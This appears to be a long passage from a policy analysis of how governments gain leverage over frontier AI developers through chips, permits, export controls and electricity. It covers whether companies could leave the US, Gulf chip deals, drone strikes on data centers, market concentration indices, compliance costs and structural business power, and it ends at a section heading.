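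Aging hardware helps the company more. A copper mine can produce for decades on the original investment, but this site needs another $30 billion of hardware after about five years to stay useful for frontier work, and the owner can then choose where to put it. A host that raises its demands once the first chips are installed may not get the next generation, so the company's bargaining position should weaken less after it invests than mining companies' positions did.

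Developers that rent have even less to lose at any one site, because the sunk money belongs to the owner.

### Could a frontier developer leave the United States?

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, published in February 2026 by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, considers what a company would have to do to escape American leverage altogether. The company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property. It could not keep using American cloud providers, because officials could act through them.

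Taking a controlled chip out of the United States is an export even if the owner doesn't sell it, so the executive branch can forbid it without asking Congress. This is hard to dispute, since the US government has restricted chip exports for years.

But a developer could leave its old chips behind and put its new ones abroad. A reader commenting on *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* on the forum LessWrong observed that over two years or more, the location of new hardware matters most. The November rule allows an American developer to expand in Norway, for instance, as long as it doesn't rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. Redwood Research replies that officials would notice a gradual departure too, and could threaten to cut chipmakers off from American equipment and software unless they stopped supplying the company. The company would keep the chips it had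 in Norway but fall behind as they aged. Expanding abroad therefore protects a developer much better against an American county or state than against the federal government.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block transactions and freeze assets in which a foreign country or national has an interest, once he declares an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. A company leaving the United States would have to lease buildings, open bank accounts and hire people in its new country, so almost any move would involve such transactions. Violating these restrictions can lead to prison.

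Redwood Research also argues that nobody could leave in secret, because hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know. Smugglers usually move a few thousand chips at a time, while a frontier developer would need millions.

Model weights are the exception, because they fit on a few hard drives. Redwood Research says that moving such intellectual property would be illegal, but another reader doubted this. The reader's case has since become stronger, because the November rule removed the AI Diffusion Rule's dedicated export control on model weights (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Still, Commerce restricted Anthropic's two newest models in June with only a private letter. A company planning to leave could try to copy its weights abroad first, but officials might restrict the transfer if they became suspicious.

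The last part of the argument is that a company that gave up its American assets would ruin itself. It would lose its American investors and most of its compute. Even paying salaries would be difficult, because every large international bank does business in the United States. One reader thought losing the investors would be enough to ruin the company, citing Crunchbase figures of $340 billion in American venture capital in 2025 against $58 billion in Europe. Redwood Research allows one exception, a company so far ahead of its competitors that it could survive the losses.

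For everyone else, leaving would be prohibitively expensive. If Anthropic kept a tenth of its roughly $2 trillion value after leaving the United States, it should stay unless American demands cost it more than about $1.8 trillion. Officials who have done this calculation shouldn't fear a threat to leave, which companies have used against regulation before.

### Staff, allies and political will

People can leave more easily than companies. Former employees of Meta and Google DeepMind founded the French developer Mistral, and the US government did not stop them. Redwood Research accepts that staff could leave, but points out that they can't take the weights, the money or enough chips. It also expects officials to react more strongly if many staff leave at once than if they leave gradually.

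The possibility that employees could leave and start a new company abroad limits American leverage the most. A new company in Paris would start well behind, but it could raise its own money and buy chips under the ordinary rules. The United States would still have the old company, but would have lost some of the people who made it valuable.

An allied government might welcome a frontier developer and defend it. Canada could provide a legal home, land and electricity, but it couldn't replace American cloud companies or guarantee a supply of chips. Redwood Research notes that the United States has pressured allies before, for instance by using secondary sanctions to make European companies comply with its sanctions on Iran. The United States could also limit the diplomatic damage by punishing only a company's leaders. Europe's efforts to depend less on American technology might eventually reduce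 this leverage, but they are far from complete.

All of this assumes a president would want to stop the company. Readers cited the administration's willingness to sell Nvidia chips to China as evidence that commercial interests might prevail. The post's author called this fair but weak evidence, because Nvidia's profits and jobs stay in the United States when it sells abroad, while a departing developer would take its profits and jobs with it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is probably a better guide. Officials who called the company a danger also threatened to force it to keep supplying Claude, so even a government that dislikes a developer may refuse to let it leave.

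### What the tariff ruling changes

On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The government had relied on the act's phrase "regulate . . . importation". The Court distinguished the power to regulate imports from the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*.

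Redwood Research sets aside the Court's tariff ruling in a footnote because tariffs are taxes, whereas blocking a company's departure would be an outright restriction. That reasoning seems right, if incomplete. Presidents have used IEEPA to freeze assets for decades, and the Court did not take that power away.

The Supreme Court's ruling against tariffs imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) may still make judges more skeptical of new uses of that law. The Daily Economy's *Six Takeaways from the Supreme Court's Tariff Ruling* argues that the ruling strengthens the major questions doctrine, under which officials need clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. Stopping a trillion-dollar company from leaving the country would be such a decision. But only three justices supported part of the opinion, according to TechNews'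 *Supreme Court overturns Trump IEEPA tariffs* (2026), so it is uncertain how broadly lower courts will apply it.

IEEPA requires a threat from abroad, and a departing developer could also argue that a move from California to Canada isn't one. The act exempts "informational materials", and the developer might claim that this covers model weights. In 2020 a federal judge relied partly on that exemption when he stopped the first Trump administration from banning downloads of TikTok.

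Courts therefore make the IEEPA step less certain than Redwood Research suggests, but they weaken its conclusion less, because the government could still refuse export licenses under a different law, and a company with frozen bank accounts might not survive a long case even if it won.

### Chips for the Gulf

Building abroad while keeping an American headquarters is much easier, and the Gulf states have tried hard to attract such projects. They have money, land and energy, but they need American permission for the chips.

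In November 2025 the US Commerce Department let two companies, G42 and Humain, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. G42 is an Emirati AI company whose chairman is the country's national security adviser, and Humain belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but does not specify them. The Observer's *U.S. Approves Advanced Chip Sales to Middle East A.I. Giants* (2025) reports that Humain planned to use Nvidia chips in a 500 MW data center for xAI, which would be xAI's first outside the United States.

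The companies' public promises give a better idea of what Washington wanted. According to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*, G42 had agreed to divest from China's Huawei, which allowed Microsoft to invest $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, and Humain vowed not to buy Huawei equipment. In February 2026 G42 also announced a system to track its chips and verify their users. An American official told Congress that the system could give policymakers "total transparency" about who uses G42's clusters in the UAE (Combs (2026), in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). G42 presumably also had commercial reasons to please Microsoft and Nvidia, but this is one of the clearer cases of chip supply changing a company's conduct.

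Washington then asked for more in a July 2026 rule. The rule gave license-free access to advanced chips to the Emirati government, G42, its cloud division Core42 and eight American companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI but not Anthropic. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the approval of G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, and they have to apply to keep it if they have not "become U.S. companies" by then.

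Nobody seems to know what G42 would have to do to meet the demand that it become a US company. It might have to register in an American state or sell a majority stake, and it has held exploratory talks about selling a majority to an American company. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) cites export control experts who had never seen such a demand.

G42 can reapply instead of meeting the demand, but the commerce secretary decides such applications case by case, on grounds of national security and foreign policy, so G42 can't know in advance what will be enough. This reverses Vernon's model, because the Gulf company has made the fixed investment and the foreign supplier can raise its terms.

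### Who could switch off a site in Abu Dhabi

Suppose Microsoft owns a data center in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati government could cut its electricity or send in the police. The US government could order Microsoft to stop serving customers there, which the company could do from Seattle. If the Emiratis seized the building, they would have the chips but need help from Microsoft or someone else to run them, and American suppliers could refuse to send spare parts. The data center can therefore keep running for long only if both governments allow it.

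If G42 owns the site, the US government has no American operator to give orders to. It has to rely on its control over future chips and on the conditions G42 has accepted. The November rule also applies to chips already installed, so the government can punish G42 for renting too many of them to Chinese companies, but the rule gives it no way to shut the chips down.

In March 2026, Iran showed that a third government could disrupt data centers by force. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones directly struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The outages disrupted banking and payments (Kahn, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026).

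Amazon divides each cloud region into availability zones, separate groups of data centers, so that the others should keep working if a fire or power failure stops one, but a war can hit several at once. Bahrain lost a second zone in April, which took the whole region offline. Most customers had already moved by September, when Amazon said it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or in one of its three Emirati zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026).

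The attacks made the Gulf a weaker alternative to the United States. By Carnegie's estimate, the UAE's two-month lead in getting power to new data centers is worth roughly $120 million for a 100 MW site. A site that size costs about $4.4 billion to build and equip, so a 3 percent chance of losing it would cancel the advantage.

The Emirati government is going ahead with a planned 5 GW campus. In May its ambassador to Washington said that the campus was under construction, that the first chips had arrived and that the country would "harden what needs hardening" (Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026)). Officials have also considered putting data centers underground. But OpenAI, which was expected to take a fifth of the campus, had still not signed a lease in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*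 (2026). The war may not be the only reason, though it surely strengthens OpenAI's negotiating position.

### Competition between US states

A company can move between U.S. states without an export license or visas for its staff. Tesla moved its legal incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024 after a shareholder vote, and Delaware could not forbid the move. A state that wants something from a developer therefore has to worry much more about losing it to another state than the federal government has to worry about losing it to another country.

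Eden and colleagues describe cities competing for investors in "locational tournaments". Suppose a data center would bring either Indiana or Ohio $500 million in net benefits, and the company would save $100 million by choosing Indiana. Ohio can offer up to $500 million in tax breaks, but Indiana can win by offering slightly more than $400 million, which would leave it with less than $100 million of the gain. If the two states had agreed not to bid, the company would have chosen Indiana anyway, and Indiana would have kept all $500 million.

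A state's leverage depends on which of the four locations it controls. California, like the EU, can bind any developer that has customers there, wherever the company is based. Data center rules are easier to escape, as long as the company hasn't built yet and another state has spare electricity.

Vernon's model applies to states too once a site exists. When Texas paused new connections in August 2026, developers in the early stages of the process could still look elsewhere. The owners of the 17 projects that needed only final approval had far less choice because they had already committed to Texas. But many campuses are built in stages, so a developer that Texas treats badly can build the next stage in another state.

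## How control of inputs can favor the largest firms

Government control over electricity, chips and permits may strengthen the largest AI companies, even if officials don't intend it. A company with campuses in several states can build its next one elsewhere if Texas treats it badly, while a start-up with a single site has to wait. It is hard to tell whether this happens, partly because a few very large companies dominated much of the industry before most of these controls existed, and partly because people who call AI concentrated often measure different things.

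### How to measure concentration

A market is concentrated when a few companies hold most of it. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the companies in the market. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the largest has about 57 percent of sales. If the other two have 22 and 21 percent, the index is

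57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174

A market with a single seller scores 10,000, and one with thousands of tiny sellers scores close to zero. Because the index squares market shares, the largest companies get most of the weight, and the leader accounts for more than three quarters of the memory score. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, which is 2.4 for memory. US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, the equivalent of between five and six equal-sized companies.

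A high HHI score does not mean that a company has power over people. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that market power is most dangerous as a form of "private governance" when people need a service, can't easily replace its provider and can't see how the provider makes decisions, and nobody can effectively review those decisions. A company that packages most of the world's AI chips has little direct power over people's lives, but a cloud company with a fifth of its market can have a great deal of power over a hospital whose records, software and staff training depend on it. The HHI would not reveal that power.

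### Concentration rises toward the factory

Akimitsu calculated or collected the index for each layer of the AI supply chain as of July 2026.

| Layer | Basis of the shares | HHI | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | Usage on one platform, OpenRouter | About 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Revenue | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | Market estimates | 2,030 | 4.9 |
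| High-bandwidth memory | Market estimates | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC's share, about 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | ASML is the only maker | 10,000 | 1 |

Production of some raw materials is just as concentrated, but by country rather than by firm. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, which gives an index of 9,804. Gallium is a by-product of refining aluminum ore, and Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it, so geology doesn't explain China's share. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared.

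Akimitsu's figures are lower bounds because he squares only the shares that a source lists separately and treats the rest as if they belonged to countless tiny companies. This makes little difference for packaging, where the index would rise only from 8,100 to 8,200 if one company held all of the remaining 10 percent.

The figure for model usage is the least reliable because it comes from OpenRouter, which passes software developers' requests on to many companies' models and so misses people who open ChatGPT directly. Models from Chinese developers accounted for about 66 percent of OpenRouter's usage in July, and no company had as much as a fifth. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites very different shares based on spending at the end of 2023, when ChatGPT had 39 percent of the generative AI market, Microsoft's products 30 percent and Google 7 percent. Those three shares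 alone give an index of 2,470. Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, and counting the two as one supplier raises the index to 4,810. The market has changed a great deal since then, but much of the gap comes from what each source counts.

How the market is defined matters just as much. Akimitsu reports a concentration index of about 490 for the companies that released frontier models in 2025, and 5,539 when he groups the 2026 models by country. Many companies release models, but most of them are American or Chinese. The 2026 figure is based on only 23 models and could change considerably.

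Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, get much lower numbers by counting business relationships. They used a language model to extract deals, investments and partnerships from more than 13,000 public documents. Their HHI is 360 for AI models and 540 for computing hardware, on a 10,000-point scale. A contract for a thousand chips counts as much as one for a million, and they expect that weighting companies by revenue would give higher figures. They conclude that concentration is rising even as more companies join the network, because the most connected tenth of companies hold a growing share of the relationships. But they also report a rise in the equivalent number of companies with equal shares, which would mean that the HHI fell.

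None of these indices measures the ability to raise prices or dictate terms, which also depends on how easily customers can switch and new companies can enter. The high scores for packaging and lithography are more informative than the low ones for models, because chip companies have almost no alternative suppliers. Akimitsu concludes that antitrust authorities have the most influence over the layers that need it least, since the worst bottlenecks are under foreign or state control.

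### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute. The table also lists Epoch AI's figures for the other large American owners, as reported in Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026).

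| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | Just under 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12% |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11% |
| Oracle | Just over 1 million | 5% |
| All Chinese companies | About 1 million | 5% |

These shares give an index of a little over 1,200, well below the 1,800 mark. But ownership is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI found that the five American companies held 63 percent of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71 percent by the end of 2025.

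Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company that rents them out, so OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in the ownership data although they use a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The estimates have wide ranges, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

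If those five developers are the whole market, its concentration index is about 2,200, which counts as highly concentrated. If the market is all the world's AI compute, the same five add only about 210 points to the index. The higher figure is more useful for judging who can train a frontier model, and the lower one for judging whether an ordinary business can find chips to rent.

The data also show that DeepMind uses only about a third of Google's chips. Google therefore has plenty of compute it could shift to DeepMind, so a shortage that stopped every firm from building would affect Google less than firms without such a reserve.

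### Why few companies can afford to build frontier models

Korinek and Vipra attribute the tendency toward few developers to costs. A company must spend heavily to train a model before it has any customers for it, but serving each additional customer costs little, so a company with more customers has a lower training cost per customer. The same model can also write code, plan holidays and check contracts, which gives a large developer many ways to recover that cost.

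The computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost about $130 million, and spending on frontier training had been growing about threefold a year. Suppose customers pay developers $100 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and each developer must spend $20 billion a year to stay at the frontier. The market can then support five developers. If the cost of staying at the frontier triples while the market only doubles, it can support three. If both triple, it can still support five. Korinek and Vipra consider it unclear whether the cost or the market will grow faster.

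They also describe a feedback loop in which a developer with a better model uses it to build the next one sooner. If progress doesn't become harder too quickly, the leader could pull so far ahead that nobody catches up. Network effects, which helped social media companies dominate, are weaker here because a person gains little from a neighbor's use of the same chatbot.

So far competition has held up better than this theory might suggest. Korinek and Vipra's first draft, in September 2023, described OpenAI as far ahead. By November 2024, 16 labs had models that beat the original GPT-4, and prices barely covered the cost of running them. xAI had a top-three model within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra take this to mean that anyone willing to spend enough can enter, but few companies can raise that much money.

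Governments might strengthen this tendency. Compliance costs are a smaller burden for large companies, exemptions for companies that supply their own power favor those with capital, scarce permits tend to go to companies already in the queue, and officials may find it easier to deal with a few big developers than with many small ones. These claims are independent, and some have much better evidence than others.

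### What compliance costs a giant and a start-up

Suppose a rule requires every developer to spend $10 million a year on documentation, lawyers and outside testing. The table compares a company about the size of OpenAI with a small start-up.

| | Giant | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $70 billion | $50 million |
| Cost of the $10 million rule | 0.014% of revenue | 20% of revenue |
| Cost if the rule takes 0.1% of revenue instead | $70 million | $50,000 |
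| Cost of the $10 million rule if it exempts revenue below $100 million | 0.014% of revenue | Nothing |

The fixed cost takes up a share of the start-up's revenue 1,400 times as large as the larger firm's. A charge proportional to revenue would remove this difference, and exempting the start-up would give it an advantage. The way a rule divides costs among firms can therefore matter more than its strictness.

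The best-known evidence comes from European privacy law. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the technology suppliers used by more than 27,000 websites around May 2018, when the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. Within a week, websites were using 15 percent fewer suppliers for their European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17 percent, largely to the benefit of Google and Facebook. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

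That study measures something slightly different from the example. The small suppliers' customers may just have thought a famous name was safer, even if those suppliers had no higher compliance costs than Google. An AI developer could face the same problem if hospitals or banks prefer a supplier that regulators already know.

According to Korinek and Vipra, the documentation and risk management duties in the EU's AI Act could be especially hard on start-ups, but its transparency duties might also help newcomers understand the leading models and compete with them. Korinek and Vipra did not measure either effect.

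Compliance costs probably matter least at the frontier. If training costs kept tripling every year after 2023, a run comparable to Gemini Ultra would cost about $3.5 billion in 2026. A company that can pay for that won't be deterred by another $10 million in compliance costs, about 0.3 percent of the total, even if it has no revenue yet. Fixed costs are a more serious threat to small companies that adapt existing models for particular jobs.

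### When a company wants a costly rule

A large company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman named this strategy "raising rivals' costs" in 1983. Suppose mandatory testing costs a leading developer $50 million a year but drives out a smaller competitor, whose customers then bring the leader an extra $200 million a year in profit. The leader gains a net $150 million a year, so it has a reason to campaign for the tests.

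OpenAI's call for mandatory testing, which could shut out cheap Chinese models, fits this pattern. But a company might also call for testing because it believes its products are dangerous or because it prefers published rules. Not all large developers welcome regulation. Meta, for example, refused to sign the EU's voluntary code.

A company's position on exemptions can help show why it supports controls. A developer that wants to burden small competitors would probably oppose exempting them, while one that worries about the most capable models should have no objection to exempting weak ones. This test works less well when the competitors are Chinese developers, whose models may be both cheap and capable.

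Companies can also raise rivals' costs without government help. Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI asked investors in its October 2024 funding round, including Nvidia, not to invest in its competitors. Companies with large websites have stopped outsiders from collecting training data there while using it for their own models.

American antitrust law does little to stop companies from seeking rules that hurt competitors. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), a small coal company claimed that the largest mine owners had agreed with the miners' union on wages that less mechanized mines could not afford. The Supreme Court held that such an agreement could be illegal, but it also confirmed that companies may lobby officials together, even if they aim to eliminate competition.

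### Who can bring their own power

Several 2026 energy rules, including the original Texas pause and New England's proposal, are easier on developers that generate their own electricity. In the Carnegie model, on-site turbines can let a data center open a year earlier. A company with cash can buy the turbines, but one that has already borrowed as much as it can has to wait.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend that governments offer faster reviews to projects that meet certain criteria, such as using clean energy, investing in the grid or making tax commitments. This would give the public something in return for speed, but it could also favor the largest firms, because the companies with the most money are best able to meet these terms.

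xAI is the best counterexample. It was a newcomer with no data centers of its own when it used gas turbines to get its first Memphis site running quickly. If it had been forced to wait for a full grid connection, the established companies would have kept their lead for longer. An exemption for self-supply helps anyone with capital, which isn't the same as helping incumbents, and xAI's founder happened to be one of the richest people in the world.

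The advantage can also be temporary. Cen and colleagues' data include an August 2026 agreement in which xAI promised Mississippi that it would remove its temporary turbines by July 2027. A start-up that can't afford turbines can rent chips from a company that has turbines, although it then pays that company's profit margin and depends on its goodwill.

### Who gets the permits

When officials stop accepting applications, they usually let the projects that are furthest along continue, as New York and Texas both did. Changing the terms for people who have already invested would be unfair, and a court might reject it. But exempting those projects means that a company arriving a month later faces a barrier that its competitors don't.

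Delay is also more dangerous for companies that borrow. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that lenders often commit money in advance, and interest that builds up during a delay can force the parties to renegotiate or abandon the deal. The four largest spenders still pay for most of their data centers out of income, so a year's wait costs them a lot but doesn't threaten their survival.

The AI Now Institute, an advocacy group critical of the large technology companies, argues that cloud companies would benefit both from continued scarcity of compute, because they control the supply, and from more efficient models, because their costs would fall and they could sell more. The point about scarcity applies to permits, because a company with chips already running can charge more when others can't get permission to build.

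But most large owners of compute are also trying to expand. A 1 GW campus takes in about $24 billion a year at the Carnegie rates. If a statewide or national shortage raised rental prices by 10 percent, its owner would earn an extra $2.4 billion a year. If the owner also had a 1 GW campus waiting for a permit, a year's delay would cost it $5.4 billion, more than twice the gain. Scarcity would benefit only owners with much more capacity running than waiting for permits, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft would be unlikely to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on construction if they preferred a shortage.

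Governments choose established companies most clearly in chip exports, where officials select companies by nationality, as in Malaysia, or by name, as in the United Arab Emirates. There may be good security reasons for these choices, but they favor established companies directly, regardless of any advantage those companies get from fixed costs.

### Do officials prefer a few large companies?

A regulator can oversee a few companies more easily than many. By May 2026 the US government had testing agreements with only five developers, and each additional agreement would require more staff, meetings and secure computers. Sastry and colleagues list a concentrated supply chain among the properties that make compute easy to govern, so a regulator that relies on compute has a practical reason to accept having few suppliers.

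The evidence that governments prefer to deal with only a few companies is mostly indirect, and a government could have that preference without acting to keep other companies out. The five developers with testing agreements had the most advanced American models, which a safety tester would choose regardless of any such preference. The EU's AI Office sent questions about training data to more than 30 companies, even though writing only to the largest would have been less work.

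Officials who want leverage also have a strong reason to prefer several developers. The Pentagon had contracts with three other companies, so it could threaten to exclude Anthropic. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, excluding it would have left the military with no frontier model, so the threat would have been much less credible. A government that depends on one company has to bargain with it, and a company that large can also use its wealth to gain political influence.

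### Concentration before the new controls

ASML was already the only maker of leading-edge lithography machines before any government paused data centers or vetted AI models. Korinek and Vipra cite an analyst's estimate that Nvidia had 98 percent of the market for data center graphics chips in early 2024. The five largest American owners raised their share of the world's compute to 71 percent before the Texas audit, New York's moratorium and the November chip rule, so none of those measures can have caused that increase.

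Older controls may have contributed, though. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022, and Epoch AI found that Chinese companies' share of the world's compute has declined. When Chinese companies buy fewer chips, Google's share of the world total rises even if Google buys nothing. This could explain part of the increase from 63 to 71 percent. Data for American owners alone would show how much.

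Many rules also exempt small companies. A university lab or a company that builds a legal assistant on someone else's model is far below the thresholds for the New York and Texas pauses and the EU's strictest duties. The thresholds help a company trying to compete with OpenAI much less, because it has to cross them before it has OpenAI's revenue. Exempting small companies therefore doesn't necessarily protect competition at the frontier.

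### Opening access and spreading capacity

Governments can require the owner of a bottleneck to serve competitors on fair terms. In 1996 FERC ordered utilities to carry other companies' electricity on the same terms as their own, so power plant owners no longer needed their own transmission lines. Korinek and Vipra suggest similar rules for AI models, which could also stop developers from giving favored customers early access. OpenAI, for example, let Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley use GPT-4 before their competitors did.

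The same open-access rule could apply to cloud companies, which might otherwise favor their own labs. Korinek and Vipra warned in 2024 that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could use that position to stifle it. OpenAI has since gained the right to buy compute elsewhere without the help of such a rule, but a less valuable customer might not have managed that. Open access also does not increase supply, so in a shortage someone still has to decide who goes without. Public compute programs add some supply, but so far much less than a frontier developer needs.

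Antitrust law is better suited to stopping mergers. When two companies merge, the HHI rises by twice the product of their shares. If Google and Microsoft combined their chips, the HHI would rise by 2 × 25 × 17 = 850, to more than 2,000. PYMNTS's *Two Bridges Too Far* explains that under the 2023 draft of the US merger guidelines, a rise of 100 points was enough to trigger a challenge if the index ended above 1,800. The final version kept the 1,800 threshold and also presumes that a merger is illegal if the combined share exceeds 30 percent, according to National Law Review.

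If Microsoft instead bought a cloud start-up with 1 percent of the chips, the index would rise by only 34 points. If it built more data centers itself, there would be no merger to review. Companies have also found ways to absorb a competitor without buying it. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI, including its founders, and paid the company $650 million for a license.

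The agencies go to court over much more concentrated markets than the guidelines require. The economist Carl Shapiro said in a discussion covered by ION Analytics that the mergers the agencies litigated between 2000 and 2020 would have led to an average index of 5,800. The Trump administration kept the 2023 guidelines, but Covington, in *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025), considered it unclear whether officials would use the guidelines' newer theories, such as those about a dominant platform buying up potential rivals. Snyder (2026), in *The 2023 Merger Guidelines and High-Tech Merger Enforcement*, describes the guidelines' effect on technology mergers as "a null result".

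Governments can also use merger review as leverage over companies. McDermott's *Antitrust M&A Snapshot* reports that the White House and senior Justice Department officials interfered in several prominent reviews. The department's antitrust chief, Gail Slater, left after reported disputes with more senior officials, according to Crowell's *Recent Developments in U.S. Merger Enforcement*. A company that needs merger approval has one more reason to please the administration, and the largest companies may be best placed to do so. Antitrust enforcement can limit concentration only if officials also apply it to companies they favor.

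### A comparison that could show cause and effect

A rise in market concentration after a new rule is weak evidence that the rule caused it, because the cost of training also increases concentration. To measure the rule's effect, researchers would need to compare places that adopted it with similar places that didn't.

Texas is a good place to test whether a pause favors the largest owners, because its pause covered only sites that connect to the ERCOT grid. Suppose the five largest owners' share of new capacity on that grid rises from 60 to 75 percent in the year after the pause. If their share also rises from 60 to 70 percent in other parts of Texas and in neighboring states without a pause, the pause explains only 5 of the 15 points.

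Even that could overstate the difference. If small developers moved from Texas to Oklahoma to escape the pause, they would lower the largest companies' share in Oklahoma. Researchers would have to track companies as well as places. They would also need data on applications that developers withdrew or never filed, because a count of finished buildings misses start-ups that give up early.

The 75 MW threshold in Texas allows another comparison, between projects just above it and just below it. But developers know the threshold, and if many of them suddenly propose 74 MW sites, the two groups will no longer be alike. That shift would still show that the rule had changed their plans.

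For chips, researchers could compare how fast American and local cloud companies grow in Malaysia before and after November 2026, then do the same in nearby countries where both groups get chips on equal terms. They should track who uses the chips as well as who owns them. If Microsoft's share of Malaysian data centers rises but it rents the new capacity to dozens of local start-ups, the rule has concentrated ownership without keeping small developers from the compute they need.

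## What governments depend on companies for

Governments that can block data centers also want companies to build them. They get economic growth, military tools and technical knowledge from these companies, so carrying out a threat to withhold permits can hurt the government too.

### Power without asking

The political scientist Charles Lindblom described this dependence in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, private companies decide how much to invest, and the government can't simply order them to invest more. But voters blame the government when jobs disappear, so officials consider how companies will react before they propose a tax or a rule. Political scientists call this influence structural power, and companies have it even if they don't ask for anything.

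Suppose a new rule for AI developers would be worth $5 billion to the country, but a fight over it might set off an investment slump that costs $100 billion. A president who puts the chance of a slump above 5 percent would drop the rule, even if no developer had threatened to spend less.

Lobbying, by contrast, is a deliberate attempt to persuade officials. Regulatory capture is when an industry's efforts lead an agency to serve that industry instead of the public. If a governor drops a moratorium because she expects developers to build in Ohio instead, that is structural power. If she drops it because the developers' lobbyists convinced her, that is lobbying. If her regulators approve projects that break their own rules because they hope to work for the developers later, that is regulatory capture.

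### Growth, weapons, knowledge and standing

The economic dependence is large. Chen's *The Big AI State*, a January 2026 brief for the research institute Data & Society, cites the economist Jason Furman's calculation that without investment in data centers and information processing technology, the US economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025. The figure overstates the dependence, because some of the money and workers would have gone to other uses, and much of the equipment comes from abroad.

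Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend at least $310 billion more in 2026 than in 2025. That increase equals roughly 1 percent of US output, though part of it goes to sites and suppliers abroad. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, reports that David Sacks, then a White House adviser, warned that a "reversal" in AI investment could cause a recession.

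Military dependence is harder to measure, because the Pentagon's small contracts with developers don't show how hard their models would be to replace. The Pentagon can do without Anthropic as long as other developers will serve it, but if every developer refused the same use, it would have no comparable substitute.

Governments also rely on developers for the facts they need to write rules. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Congress has to ask because it can't observe what happens inside the companies. Government testers have reduced this dependence by examining dozens of models, but they do so under voluntary agreements.

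National standing is the hardest of these needs to measure. Fox News reports that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has called opposition to data centers a "surrender" to China. An official who believes that will hesitate to slow American developers. Voters seem less convinced. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler quote a Republican lobbyist who said the "beat China" message failed where her party most needed it.

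All of this matters more to a president than to a county council, because a boom in AI investment helps the whole country's growth figures and stock market, while the people next to a data center live with its noise and its use of land and water. Counties do get tax revenue, and a proposed campus in Kokomo, Indiana, should bring in $44 million to $55 million a year in property tax once complete, according to Indiana Public Media's *Coalition of AI giants, labor unions proposes uniform guardrails for Indiana data* (2026). Even so, by August at least 24 Indiana counties had passed moratoriums on data centers and three had banned them. These restrictions conflict with the theory of structural power, which predicts that places competing for investment will give way to companies.

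### The campaign against local moratoriums

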